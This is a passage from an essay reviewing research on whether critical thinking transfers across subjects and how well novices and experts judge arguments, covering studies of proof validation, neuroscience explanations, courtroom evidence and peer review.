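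In *Critical Thinking*, the psychologist Daniel Willingham (2008) draws a similar conclusion from research on learning. He argues that critical thinking depends on what people know and have practised, and is not a set of skills they can use at any time and in any context, which is why three-year-olds can do it and trained scientists can fail at it. He recommends teaching the particular skills each subject needs. History students, for example, should learn to interpret a document in the light of who wrote it. KQED, reporting on his work, says authorship matters less in science than whether the researchers followed the scientific method.

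His best evidence concerns transfer, the use of a skill on problems unlike those it was learned on. In *How to teach critical thinking*, a paper for the education department of New South Wales, Willingham (2019) concludes that explicit teaching works but that the evidence on transfer is mixed. An article of the same name for the Chartered College of Teaching describes an experiment in which students learned principles for evaluating evidence in psychology. They later evaluated such evidence better than students who had learned about memory instead. According to the article, this is unsurprising, because the students had practised a strategy on one type of problem and were then tested on the same type. Teachers who have a class analyse newspaper editorials usually hope the students will also get better at analysing other kinds of argument.

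The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In 1989 Ennis distinguished three versions of the claim that critical thinking is specific to subjects. Roughly, the first is that people need background knowledge to think well in a domain and seldom transfer what they learn to another; the second is that fields differ in what counts as a good reason; and the third is that general critical thinking makes no sense even as an idea. He saw valuable insights in the first two, though he thought "domain", "field" and "subject" were too vague to settle much. Davies's *In Defence of Generalisation* (2013), a reply to Moore, who defends McPeck's side, treats the general and subject-specific approaches as complementary.

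It seems that one can accept general standards while doubting that people can apply them without domain knowledge. Only experiments can answer the further question of whether people who learn to apply the standards in one subject then do so in others.

### Parole officers and philosophers

In *The Skills of Argument* (1991), the psychologist Deanna Kuhn compared people who knew a topic well with people trained in reasoning. Baron (1992) describes the study in his review, *The Skills of Argument by Deanna Kuhn*. Kuhn interviewed 160 people aged 14 to 69 about the causes of unemployment, school failure, and prisoners' return to crime. She then asked them how they knew, what someone who disagreed might say, and what evidence would prove them wrong.

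About half of the answers to each kind of question were successful. People who had a college education, or were heading for one, did considerably better than others, while age and sex made almost no difference. People who failed often answered a request for evidence with a story that illustrated their theory. Most people thought their answers proved them right, and their confidence was unrelated to the quality of those answers.

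Kuhn also interviewed five parole officers, five teachers and five graduate students in philosophy. According to Baron, familiarity with a topic had no effect, and the philosophy students gave successful answers to every question. In the summary of her chapter *The role of expertise* (1991), Kuhn reports that people in the main sample reasoned only slightly better about topics they had personal experience with.

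At the end of the interview, she showed people two pieces of useless evidence. One was a story about an individual that mentioned no causes. The other was a study of 25 prisoners or pupils, with no comparison group, in which different experts found support for three different causes. Most people took this evidence to support their own theory, and only the philosophers consistently said it was useless.

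This is good evidence that some reasoning skills carry across topics, but there were only five philosophers, and they may have reasoned this well before they studied philosophy. Baron wonders how they would have judged useful evidence, since a person who dismissed every study would have done equally well on this part.

The scoring also left little room for domain knowledge to help. Kuhn assessed whether people gave the kind of answer she had asked for, such as evidence distinct from the theory itself, so a parole officer would not have scored higher for having a more accurate theory of reoffending. She also did not count a description of how a cause works as real evidence for it, but Baron objects that it sometimes is. If someone claims that electromagnetic fields cause cancer, for example, it matters whether living tissue contains particles that respond to magnets. Judging that evidence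 requires knowledge of biology, which philosophers do not usually have.

### Students and scientists

In *Judging the plausibility of arguments in scientific texts*, Von der Mühlen, Richter and colleagues (2016) compared how 20 first-year psychology students and 20 psychologists judged other people's arguments. The psychologists were eight postdoctoral researchers and twelve doctoral students close to finishing. Each participant read two texts about theories of smoking, one silently and one while thinking aloud, and judged each argument plausible or implausible. The researchers told them to consider how well each argument held together and to ignore their own opinions and prior knowledge of the content.

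Five of the 22 items in each text were weak arguments, each with a different fault: circular reasoning, contradiction, a false choice, a wrong example or overgeneralisation. The circular argument was that some people react more sensitively to nicotine because they are more susceptible to it. The contradictory one was that the share of teenagers who smoke falls from 80 to 50 per cent towards the end of adolescence, which implies that interest in smoking increases.

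| | Students | Scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 71% | 81% |
| Weak arguments caught | 58% | 76% |
| Strong arguments accepted | 81% | 85% |
| Faults named correctly | 39% | 60% |
| Parts of an argument identified | 42% | 66% |
| Average time per item | 24 seconds | 34 seconds |

The scientists' advantage came from catching weak arguments. On strong arguments, the difference between the two groups was small enough to be due to chance.

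The recordings help explain this. Scientists based 47 per cent of their judgments on whether the parts of the argument fitted together and 27 per cent on intuition. For students, the figures were 12 and 44 per cent. One student said of the circular item about nicotine, "I don't know why, but that just doesn't sound plausible to me". Another gave his own opinion that some people are simply more addicted than others. A scientist pointed out that "sensitive" and "susceptible" mean basically the same thing.

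When people checked whether the parts of an argument fitted together, they were right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent when they didn't. This checking explained only part of the scientists' greater accuracy.

The researchers chose faults obvious enough to detect without formal training in argumentation. Readers also don't need to know about smoking to see that a fall from 80 to 50 per cent does not show growing interest. So the gap mostly reflects skill in reading arguments rather than knowledge of the facts. Even the scientists missed about a quarter of these faults.

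The scientists were psychologists reading psychology, and von der Mühlen acknowledges that the study doesn't show whether they would have done as well in another field. They were also a select group who may already have been better at judging arguments than their classmates when they were students.

In a separate task, people matched passages to Toulmin's five parts. The students were weakest on warrants and backings, identifying only 25 per cent of warrants and 20 per cent of backings, which is little better than guessing. Someone who can't identify a printed warrant is unlikely to reconstruct an unstated one.

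In a 1996 study by Shaw, undergraduates and graduate students were far more likely to object to the truth of a premise or conclusion than to the connection between the premises and the conclusion. This is a problem for novices, because they often can't tell whether the premises are true, and most of the faults they could catch are in the connection.

*The ability to evaluate arguments in scientific texts* (Münchow, Richter and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar test of 225 students, mainly of psychology and teaching. The students judged 74 per cent of the arguments correctly but named only 36 per cent of the faults. They found flawed arguments harder to judge than good ones, and spent longer on a flawed argument when they caught the flaw than when they missed it. Catching even a visible fault therefore seems to take deliberate effort, unlike noticing that a statement such as "soft soap is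 edible" is false.

The easiest flawed item gave a father's obvious enjoyment of his cigarette as an example of how children get a negative impression of smoking. The hardest stated that focusing on themselves makes people more conscious of the gap between their ideal and actual selves, because they then perceive the gap more clearly. This is circular, like saying that a drug works because it is effective, but the psychological vocabulary makes the circularity harder to see.

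Students with higher verbal intelligence did better on the test, though the correlation was moderate (0.34). Among the 77 who reported their university grades, those who were better at naming faults had better grades, even after the researchers controlled for verbal intelligence and school grades. Münchow and colleagues regard the ability as general, but think that people acquire it within a discipline and that researchers have to test it with material from that discipline. That is sensible, but they used only psychology texts, so they could not test whether the ability is general.

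### What training changes

People can learn to catch visible faults. Larson, Britt and Kurby (2009) found that a tutorial improved students' judgments of short arguments when it gave them immediate feedback. Von der Mühlen later ran two experiments that compared trained students with a group that practised speed reading. In one, students who learned Toulmin's scheme became better at identifying the parts of complex arguments, and those with the best grades gained most. In the other, students who learned about common fallacies and the standards for judging arguments became better at telling strong arguments from weak ones and at recognising their parts.

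Broader training in good thinking may not help people judge arguments. *Rational Thinking and Argument Evaluation in Higher Education Students*, presented in April 2026, reports an experiment with 149 students. Some took a short computer course on cognitive biases and careful decision-making, with practice tasks and feedback, while others learned a reading strategy. At the start, students who reasoned better in general also tended to judge arguments better, with a correlation of 0.30. The course improved general reasoning, but both groups got better at judging arguments and the course gave no advantage. They may have improved because they had already taken a version of the test. Early results from another 108 students were similar.

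The course was brief, and a longer one might have had more effect. But judging arguments and avoiding cognitive biases are both supposed to be general skills, and the students still did not transfer what they had learned from one to the other. This supports Willingham's doubts and suggests that anyone who wants people to catch circular arguments should teach that skill directly.

### Where the general skill stops

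On this evidence, Ennis is largely right about faults visible on the page. People with the right training or experience catch more of them, and probably do so even on topics they have not studied. But the German tests relied on visible faults, so a good score does not show that someone would have noticed the false premise about Mr Lee's heartbeat or asked whether he was bleeding. McPeck's view is more convincing for faults like those.

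A novice who is skilled at analyzing arguments can still identify what she needs to find out. Given the argument from extra heartbeats, she can state the warrant, notice that the doctor has offered no backing for it, and ask a cardiologist whether it is true. If she can consult one, she has an advantage over a reader who just feels that something is wrong.

A reader who is good at spotting gaps in arguments but doesn't know the subject may be misled by that skill if she has nobody to ask. Experts writing for one another leave out assumptions that their colleagues take for granted, so she may see gaps in a sound argument and think a worse one is complete because it spells everything out.

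A speaker can also fix a visible fault and still leave the argument unsound. If the novice objects that the doctor's circular argument gives no reason for the treatment, the doctor can reply that anticoagulants will restore Mr Lee's normal heartbeat. The novice would probably think this a better argument, because it now gives a reason and she does not know that the reason is false.

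## Can novices tell sound arguments from unsound ones?

Researchers have tested this by showing people arguments of known quality and counting how many they judged correctly. The arguments have included mathematical proofs, explanations of psychological findings, summaries of research papers and expert evidence in court. Novices did little better than chance in some tests and fairly well in others. Much of the difference seems to come from the kind of fault they had to find and the exact question they were asked.

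### A proof of the wrong thing

Proofs are a good starting point because each line should follow from definitions, known results or earlier lines. A reader who knows the definitions can therefore in principle check the whole proof without taking any facts on trust.

Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, asked eight American undergraduates to judge four short arguments for the theorem that if the square of a positive whole number is a multiple of 3, then so is the number. For example, 36 is a multiple of 3, and so is its square root, 6. The students were majoring in mathematics or in teaching it, had all taken calculus, and were a few weeks into a course on writing proofs. Earlier students on the course had written the four arguments for a take-home test. The theorem is true, but Selden and Selden counted only one of the arguments as a proof of it.

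One of the other three goes roughly like this:

1. Take a positive whole number n whose square is a multiple of 3.
2. Then n = 3m, where m is also a positive whole number.
3. So n² = (3m)² = 9m² = 3(3m²).
4. This is 3m times 3m, so m is a multiple of 3.

The main fault is in line 2. If n² is a multiple of 3, we can write n² = 3m, but we can't yet write n = 3m, because that already says that n is a multiple of 3, which is what the argument is supposed to prove. Line 3 then shows, correctly, that the square of a multiple of 3 is a multiple of 3. This is the converse of the theorem. It is also true, but it is much easier to prove and nobody had asked for it. (Line 4 adds a slip, since the author probably meant n² and not m.)

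A reader who checks only the calculations in line 3 will find nothing wrong. On first reading, four of the eight students said this argument was a proof, two were unsure and two said it wasn't. One student liked it and said she could "see it better than the rest".

The real proof starts from a number that is not a multiple of 3, which leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3. A little algebra shows that its square leaves a remainder of 1 in both cases, so the square isn't a multiple of 3 either. Five students accepted this proof at first and three were unsure.

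Across all four arguments, the students' first judgments were right 15 times out of 32, wrong 8 times and unsure 9 times. Selden and Selden remark that students would probably have done about as well by chance. This is a little harsh, because it counts "unsure" as a failure. When students gave a definite answer, they were right 15 times out of 23, but that is too few judgments to be confident that they did better than guessing.

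The students then reread the arguments, discussed them with the interviewer, and had to decide whether each was a proof. This time they were right 26 times out of 32. The interviewer asked them to explain their thinking but never told them whether an argument was a proof. A student whom Selden and Selden call KC first thought that the argument above was a proof and spent some time on its wording. When the interviewer asked whether she had finished, she looked again and, after 30 seconds of silence, said she no longer thought it was one. When asked where the m had come from, she found the mistake in line 2. She began the hour with one correct judgment and ended with four.

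The interviewer was also the students' teacher, and a teacher who keeps asking questions about an argument may suggest that something is wrong with it. But the students' judgments of the real proof improved too, and all eight accepted it in the end, so they were not just taking the questions as a hint to say no. They had also seen all four arguments by then and could compare them. The interviewer explained a few conventions of proof writing, but nobody taught them anything new about multiples of 3. Like the readers who miss the error about Moses, they seem to have had most of the knowledge they needed and failed to use it.

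Selden and Selden's observations help explain this. Most of the errors the students pointed out were in notation and calculation. In the messiest of the four arguments, one line contains four mistakes that don't affect the outcome, because the next line only repeats an assumption. Most students spent a long time trying to make sense of it. Only two students correctly said that the argument above proves the converse, and they were the only two who had proved the theorem themselves at the start of the interview. The students' descriptions of how they read proofs sounded thorough and competent, but in practice they relied a good deal on whether an argument felt as if it made sense.

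### Right verdicts for bad reasons

*How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* (Weber, 2008) summarises other studies of students and teachers that had similar results. Alcock and Weber (2005) showed 13 mathematics undergraduates a flawed proof in real analysis, the theory behind calculus. Six rejected it, but only two of them had a legitimate mathematical reason.

Counting correct verdicts can make people look better at judging arguments than they are. A student who rejects a bad proof because she dislikes its notation would probably reject a good proof with the same notation. To find the fault reliably, students had to work out the unstated warrants and ask whether they were true, and most of the students in this study did not.

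Teachers also have trouble with proofs. Knuth (2002) interviewed 16 highly qualified secondary school teachers and found that many would accept flawed arguments. Martin and Harel (1989) found that trainee primary teachers often judged a proof by its layout, which a reader can do without following the argument. They would accept a flawed proof set out in the traditional two columns and reject a valid one written in paragraphs.

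### Where beginners look

In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) gave six purported proofs to 18 first-year mathematics students, who had done well at school, and to 12 research mathematicians at the same British university. Each person read the proofs alone, with no time limit, on a screen that tracked their eye movements.

Three of the six proofs contained clear mistakes. None of the mathematicians accepted any of these, while nine, eleven and eight of the 18 students did. Overall, the students accepted these proofs slightly more than half the time.

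Selden and Selden had used four of the six, so the results can be compared side by side. The first two columns of numbers show how many correct judgments the American students made, and the last two show how many people in the British study accepted the argument.

| Argument | Fault | Right at first (of 8) | Right at the end (of 8) | Students accepting (of 18) | Mathematicians accepting (of 12) |
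|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd and even numbers | Many errors, and the conclusion doesn't follow | 4 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Remainders | None, according to Selden and Selden | 5 | 8 | 11 | 7 |
| Missing step | Goes straight from "3 divides n × n" to "3 divides n" | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Converse | Assumes what it should prove | 2 | 7 | 11 | 0 |

As many British students accepted the argument for the converse as accepted the real proof, a clear failure to tell the two apart. They did much better on the argument with a missing step, which only four of them accepted. The same reasoning would show, wrongly, that 6 is a multiple of 4 because 36 is. The mathematicians disagreed among themselves about this argument and the real proof, for reasons discussed in the next section.

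The eye tracking gives some support to Selden and Selden's view that beginners concentrate on the surface of a proof. The students spent 55 per cent of their reading time on formulae, compared with 45 per cent for the mathematicians. Both groups looked at the formulae for about six minutes in total, but the mathematicians spent longer on the words, which contain most of the logic.

The mathematicians also moved their eyes from one line to another about 50 per cent more often, mostly between neighbouring lines. Inglis and Alcock suspected that they were looking for the warrant that would justify each step. To test this, they took an argument that there are infinitely many primes of a certain kind and counted how often readers looked from a line back to the one before it and then returned. The mathematicians did this an average of 14.9 more times for steps that needed a warrant than for steps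 that didn't. For the students, the difference was 5.0. The students seem to have had some idea of where a justification was needed but put less effort into finding one. Eye movements show only where people are looking, so the study doesn't establish that looking in the right places led the mathematicians to the right answer.

The argument about primes depends on a false statement. According to its fifth line, any number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves a remainder of 1. But 9 leaves a remainder of 1, and its only prime factor is 3, which leaves a remainder of 3. Eight of the 18 students accepted the argument anyway.

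Anyone who can divide by 4 could have found this counterexample by trying a few small numbers. Mathematics is unusual in that a reader with enough time can often work out that a premise is false. A reader couldn't work out by thought alone whether anticoagulants restore Mr Lee's heartbeat.

### Students who did better

*Validation of Mathematical Proofs* (2009), by the Assessment & Evaluation Center for Inquiry-Based Learning in Mathematics, is more encouraging. Its researchers, based at the University of Colorado, interviewed 24 number theory students, 14 of whom were taking a course that emphasised working through problems instead of listening to lectures. Each student read up to ten arguments and rated from 1 to 5 how well they understood each one and how convincing they found it.

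Students on the inquiry course rated valid arguments 4.3 on average for how convincing they were, and invalid ones 3.0. The other students rated valid arguments 4.0 and invalid ones 3.4. Most students in both groups also recognised the valid arguments as proofs. The students could tell valid arguments from invalid ones to some extent, but on average they still found the invalid ones fairly convincing.

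The students also thought they understood the invalid arguments about as well as the valid ones, rating their understanding of both above 4 out of 5. So difficulty following an argument apparently gave them little warning that it was flawed.

The type of fault made a difference. Both groups recognised that a calculus argument which relied on a picture was not a proof. When a number theory argument looked like a proof but had the wrong structure, students on the inquiry course more often said that it wasn't a proof, while the others more often called it fully rigorous. Mathematics students hear early on that a picture doesn't prove anything, so they can reject the calculus argument once they notice that it relies on one, but they have to follow the reasoning in the number theory argument to reject it.

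The centre acknowledges that the study was small and that its volunteers were good students. They had also chosen a course in number theory, so they were less like novices than the students in the other studies. And they rated how convinced they were, which is not quite the same as judging whether an argument is valid. An argument that falls short of a proof may reasonably convince someone that a statement is true, just as a few examples may persuade her that a pattern holds.

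### Brain scans and circular explanations

The best-known experiments of this kind outside mathematics concern explanations that mention the brain. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg, Keil and colleagues described 18 findings from psychology and asked people how satisfying they found an explanation of each. Some explanations were good, and others only restated the finding. The researchers also wrote versions of each with a statement about the brain that added nothing to the explanation.

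One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people find it hard to take the point of view of someone who may not know the fact. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. The versions with neuroscience first cited brain scans and attributed the effect to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge.

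Weisberg, Keil and colleagues tested 81 novices, 22 students on a cognitive neuroscience course and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups rated good explanations higher than bad ones. Adding neuroscience made the bad explanations more satisfying to novices and students but not to experts, who thought it made the good explanations worse.

So even in this study, novices could on average tell a good explanation from a circular one. How much the neuroscience mattered to them isn't clear, because a small difference on a satisfaction scale is hard to interpret. In Discover's *Critiquing a Classic*, an otherwise admiring post about the study, the blogger complains that one can't say whether the differences are large or small.

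In a follow-up, *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) asked students and online workers to rate explanations from −3 to +3. Good explanations scored 0.71 points higher than bad ones on average (0.58 against −0.13). This difference was about three times as large as the one between explanations with and without neuroscience, which was 0.23 points (0.34 against 0.11). Long explanations beat short ones by about 0.23 points too.

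In their second experiment, about 260 people saw a good explanation and a bad one side by side and chose the more satisfying one or said the two were equal. They chose the good one 63.5 per cent of the time when neither explanation mentioned the brain, and 72 per cent of the time when both did. When only the bad explanation mentioned it, they chose the good one 51.7 per cent of the time. Someone choosing at random among the three options would have picked the good explanation a third of the time.

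The drop came mainly from the undergraduates, who were also more likely than the online workers to say that the brain added something to an explanation. One participant wrote that an explanation "seems more factual because it is talking about brain parts", while another dismissed the same kind of material as "mumbo jumbo about the frontal lobes".

These figures probably overstate how well people usually spot circular explanations. Weisberg and colleagues used only four of the original 18 findings, choosing ones for which people in a pilot study had consistently rated the bad explanation lower. Even among these four, one pair was difficult. Its good and bad versions differed in only a few words, and about twice as many people called them equal as for the other pairs.

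In a third experiment, plain references to brain scans worked as well as technical terms such as "fMRI" and "parietal lobe". In other experiments with 385 students, Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) found that irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of both good and circular explanations, and that adding pictures of brain scans had no further effect.

### A larger test

In *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) began with a demonstration that one of them had used in lectures at the University of Göttingen. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one explanation of why people overestimate what others know, on a scale from −2 to 2. The bad explanation scored about zero with or without neuroscience. The good one scored 0.83 on its own but only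 0.28 with neuroscience added, so these students seem to have found the brain scans distracting.

Results varied a great deal between classes, and the pattern became stable only after about 400 students had taken part. Results from any one year could have led to quite a different conclusion. Studies with eight or thirteen participants could mislead in the same way.

The researchers then ran an online study with 430 people, ranging from those with no school-leaving qualification to neuroscience professors. Each rated up to four of the original 18 explanations. People at every level of expertise preferred good explanations to bad ones, but not by much. On a scale from −3 to +3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20. The finding being explained affected ratings about as much as the quality of the explanation did.

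Adding neuroscience raised ratings among people with less expertise, and this effect shrank as expertise increased. Väth and colleagues conclude that their results broadly agree with the earlier ones. They also cite a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin of 60 experiments with about 13,800 people, which found a small but reliable effect of neuroscience on laypeople. The effect is probably real, but its small average size suggests that adding neuroscience won't make most people mistake a very bad explanation for a very good one.

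More surprisingly, experts weren't significantly better than anyone else at telling good explanations from bad ones. Some people with years of academic experience gave high ratings to explanations that explained nothing. This might partly reflect the size of the study, since the researchers had hoped for 1,000 participants and had only 84 people in the top two categories of expertise. But the gap between experts' ratings of good and bad explanations was much larger in an experiment by Hopkins and colleagues that the paper describes, where good explanations averaged 1.53 and bad ones −0.66.

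But it would be unsurprising if neuroscientists had only a small advantage here. A reader can see that an explanation repeats the finding by comparing two sentences, and knowing about the brain doesn't help much with that. Expertise helps more in judging whether the statement about the frontal lobe explains anything. A novice may notice that the explanation itself gives no mechanism and still assume that the brain scans supply one.

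### An equation from another paper

Mathematics can impress readers in a similar way. In *The nonsense math effect* (2012), Kimmo Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of research from two abstracts, one in evolutionary anthropology and one in sociology. He added to one abstract a sentence containing an equation, taken from an unrelated paper, that made no sense in its new context. People tended to rate the research higher when its abstract included the equation, but those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology did not. Weisberg and colleagues mention the result as a parallel to their own.

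These participants were all highly educated and used to reading research, so general ability was evidently not enough to protect them. They needed enough familiarity with equations to expect the symbols to mean something and to notice that these didn't, but they didn't need to know any anthropology. Eriksson compared people who had chosen different fields, so he couldn't separate the effect of their training from whatever had led them to choose it.

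An abstract also gives readers very little information for judging the work. Someone who believes that mathematical work tends to be more careful might reasonably take an equation as weak evidence of quality, and a reader who can't check the equation has no evidence to weigh against that.

### Judges and jurors

Courts regularly ask people to judge arguments on subjects they don't know. In the United States, judges in many courts must decide whether an expert's methods are reliable enough for a jury to hear the evidence, and the jurors then decide how much weight to give it. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, judges may consider whether a theory can be tested, how often a method gives wrong results, whether other scientists have reviewed the work, and whether the field accepts it.

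Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 state trial judges for *Asking the gatekeepers* (2001). Most agreed that judges should screen scientific evidence. But only 5 per cent showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, the idea that a scientific theory must be open to disproof, and only 4 per cent did so for error rates. The survey tested whether judges could explain these ideas, and some who couldn't might still recognise a badly designed study.

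Kovera and McAuliff tested this more directly in *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations of psychological science* (2000). Judges in Florida read about a workplace harassment case in which an expert wanted to present a study. In some versions the study was sound. In others it lacked a proper control group, failed to separate two possible causes, or was run by someone who could have influenced the results. The judges were no more likely to admit the sound study than the flawed ones.

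Jurors may do slightly better with the simplest of these faults, a missing control group. McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2009) gave 248 jury-eligible people a similar task based on a trial for child sexual abuse. The participants rated the sound study above the one without a control group, but not above the versions with the other two faults.

A reader can find these faults without knowing any psychology, because the description of the study contains all the necessary information, but she needs to know something about how studies can go wrong. A missing control group is probably the easiest fault to notice, because the obvious question, "compared with what?", has no answer. When a study has a comparison but two possible causes are confounded, the reader has to think of another difference between the groups that could explain the result.

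These experiments used written summaries. In a real trial, the other side can cross-examine the expert or call one of its own, which might draw attention to the fault as the interviewer's questions did for KC. But a lawyer can just as easily raise doubts about a good study.

The experiments on brain explanations prompted much of the later research on brain evidence in court, according to *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom*. People worried that jurors would be unable to resist such evidence. So far the effect seems weaker in legal settings. In the experiments that Bennett and McLaughlin collected, irrelevant neuroscience influenced mock jurors' verdicts less than it influenced how satisfying people found an explanation. This is somewhat reassuring, because people can find an explanation satisfying without acting on it.

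### Preferring the better argument and rejecting the worse one

Novices can, at least sometimes, tell sound arguments from unsound ones. The students in Colorado found valid arguments more convincing than invalid ones, and people who had never been to university preferred real explanations to restatements. Von der Mühlen and colleagues found that first-year psychology students accepted strong arguments much more often than weak ones.

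A person can prefer sound arguments to unsound ones and still accept most of the unsound ones. Someone who rates a sound argument 4.3 and an unsound one 3.0 has told them apart, but she might still believe the unsound one if she saw it alone. The second experiment by Weisberg and colleagues made the task easier by showing a real explanation to everyone who saw a circular one. As they point out, people rarely have to evaluate several explanations of the same thing.

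The claim that novices cannot tell sound arguments from unsound ones held up better when people judged a single argument. It is close to true for beginners evaluating a proof whose steps look tidy but don't establish the theorem. It also fits judges deciding whether a study supports its conclusion, at least when the flaw is subtler than a missing control group. It fits much less well when the argument is a circular explanation in plain language or a picture offered as a proof. Students did better on proofs when they were questioned, which suggests that some failures come from not looking hard enough, so "cannot" may be the wrong word even for proofs.

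Like the German tests of students and scientists, all of these experiments used faults that a reader could in principle find in the text. A reader could check even the false statement about remainders by trying the number 9. The results therefore provide little evidence about arguments with false premises that only an expert would recognise, or arguments that leave out something important.

The doctor's arguments about Mr Lee would be a better test of that. Researchers could give some people the sound argument for an anticoagulant and others the argument that the drug will restore his heartbeat, written with the same care and at the same length. Cardiologists should accept the first and reject the second. People who knew no cardiology could do the same only if the wording somehow showed that the premise was false, and a doctor who sincerely believed the premise would have no reason to word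 the argument differently.

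## How far does an expert's competence reach?

None of the research mathematicians Inglis and Alcock tested accepted a proof with a clear mistake. To see how mathematicians catch such mistakes, Weber asked eight mathematicians to think aloud while they read arguments in number theory. These included the four about multiples of 3 that Selden and Selden had given to students, and the flawed one about primes. All eight were active researchers, but none specialised in number theory, so they were working slightly outside their own fields.

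### How mathematicians check a proof

Seven of the eight mathematicians checked the structure of an argument before its individual lines, working out what kind of proof the author was attempting and whether the starting assumptions were allowed. This was enough to expose the argument that proves the converse of the theorem. One mathematician read "n = 3m", remarked that the author was assuming the conclusion, and rejected the argument at once.

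They then went through the lines, judging 225 statements between them. They accepted 122 immediately, rejected 20 and couldn't decide about 6. They hesitated over the other 77 before finding a reason to accept them. For 15 of these, they constructed a short proof of the doubtful step, for 33 they sketched an informal reason, and for 19 they relied on examples. The remaining 10 fitted no pattern.

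One line, for instance, was the claim that a number could not be a perfect square because it left a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. One mathematician squared 2k + 1, got 4(k² + k) + 1, and saw that an odd square always leaves a remainder of 1. Another tried the squares of 5, 6, 7 and 8, noticed that the remainders were only 1 or 0, then tested the square of 24 and moved on.

A reader who is used to proofs can spot a circular one in any branch of mathematics. But to fill in a missing justification in number theory, she usually has to know the particular theorem the step relies on, or enough about the subject to work it out.

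Choosing examples also takes some knowledge. The false statement about remainders in the argument on primes holds for 5, 13 and 17, so someone who tests only those numbers won't see that it fails for 9 and 21. One of Weber's mathematicians, checking a different claim about powers of 2, tried powers of 2 first, then odd numbers, and then even numbers that were not powers of 2, because he could see that these were the ways the claim might fail.

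The 122 immediate acceptances probably relied most on stored knowledge. A mathematician who passes over a line because she knows it is true looks the same as a student who passes over it because she notices nothing wrong. The difference shows only when a line is false, and all eight mathematicians rejected all three badly flawed arguments.

Even so, this kind of checking doesn't guarantee that a proof is correct. Twice, a mathematician accepted a general statement after trying a single example. *How mathematicians obtain conviction*, by Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, describes a survey of 54 mathematicians with refereeing experience. Of these, 43 per cent agreed that they commonly settle a doubt with one or more well-chosen examples and read on, while 28 per cent disagreed. The paper also cites a 1972 estimate that half of published proofs contain errors. Experts also seem to use plausibility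 checks when they read proofs, though their background beliefs are much better than a novice's.

### Where mathematicians disagree

Weber's eight mathematicians disagreed about whether to accept the student argument that goes straight from "3 divides n × n" to "3 divides n". The step is correct because 3 is prime, and a prime that divides a product must divide one of the numbers multiplied. The same step fails for 4, which isn't prime, because 4 divides 6 × 6 but not 6. All eight saw that the theorem about primes would fill the gap, but five rejected the argument, two accepted it, and one said the answer depended on what the student's course had already proved. Seven of the eight accepted the real proof, and the other objected to its awkward opening lines.

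Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians about a short calculus proof that the integral of 1/x is ln(x) plus a constant. They told the mathematicians that its author had submitted it to the *Mathematical Gazette*, a journal for a general mathematical readership.

The calculus proof swaps the order of two operations, taking a limit and integrating, without showing that this is allowed. The swap is valid here, but in other cases it can change the answer. For example, a rectangle of height n and width 1/n, with its left side at zero, always has area 1, so the limit of the areas is 1. But the rectangle gets narrower as n grows, so at any fixed point to the right of zero its height eventually drops to 0. If we take the limit of the heights first and then integrate, we get an area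 of 0.

Twenty-nine of the mathematicians (27 per cent) judged the proof valid and 80 (73 per cent) judged it invalid. Half of the applied mathematicians accepted it, compared with 17 per cent of the pure mathematicians. Those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it.

To test whether the people who accepted the proof had missed the swap, the researchers told everyone that another mathematician had criticised the proof for it. Over 80 per cent of both groups thought the criticism reasonable, but 24 of the 29 who had accepted the proof said it didn't make the proof invalid. The more natural reading is that applied and pure mathematicians differ about how much an author may leave out, perhaps because applied mathematicians make such swaps routinely and they seldom cause errors. Some of the 24 may also have been defending their first answer.

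Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, found less disagreement. They showed 94 mathematicians five arguments. The mathematicians were split over one that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, but largely agreed about typical proofs. So experts in the same subject can usually agree on whether a standard proof works, and disagree mostly in borderline cases. In the calculus study, nobody needed to doubt the theorem, which is well known. The mathematicians were divided over whether the argument was complete, which depends partly on the conventions of their own branch.

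Who wrote the argument matters too. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians judged identical arguments differently depending on whether they believed a colleague or a student had written them. Some of Weber's mathematicians admitted to doing this. One said he usually assumes that something strange in a student's proof is nonsense, but looks deeper when the author is a mathematician. This saves time, but it means part of an expert's verdict can come from source vigilance, the assessment of how far to trust the author.

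### Errors planted in papers

Scientific papers are harder to check than short proofs, because the faults can be in a study's design, analysis or interpretation. Journals ask other researchers to review papers before publication, and several have tested their reviewers by planting errors.

Fiona Godlee of the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and two colleagues put eight errors into a paper that the journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied found a median of two. Nobody found more than five, and 16 per cent found none. In another experiment reported in 1998, William Baxt and colleagues put 10 major and 13 minor errors into an invented trial of a migraine treatment and sent it to reviewers for the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The 203 who responded found about a third of the major errors, and 68 per cent of the reviewers did not notice that the results did not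 support the conclusions.

The largest of these experiments also tested training. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three papers and sent the papers, months apart, to 607 *BMJ* reviewers. After the first paper, one group attended a day's workshop, another received a package to study at home, and a third had no training. According to a later analysis, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), the reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

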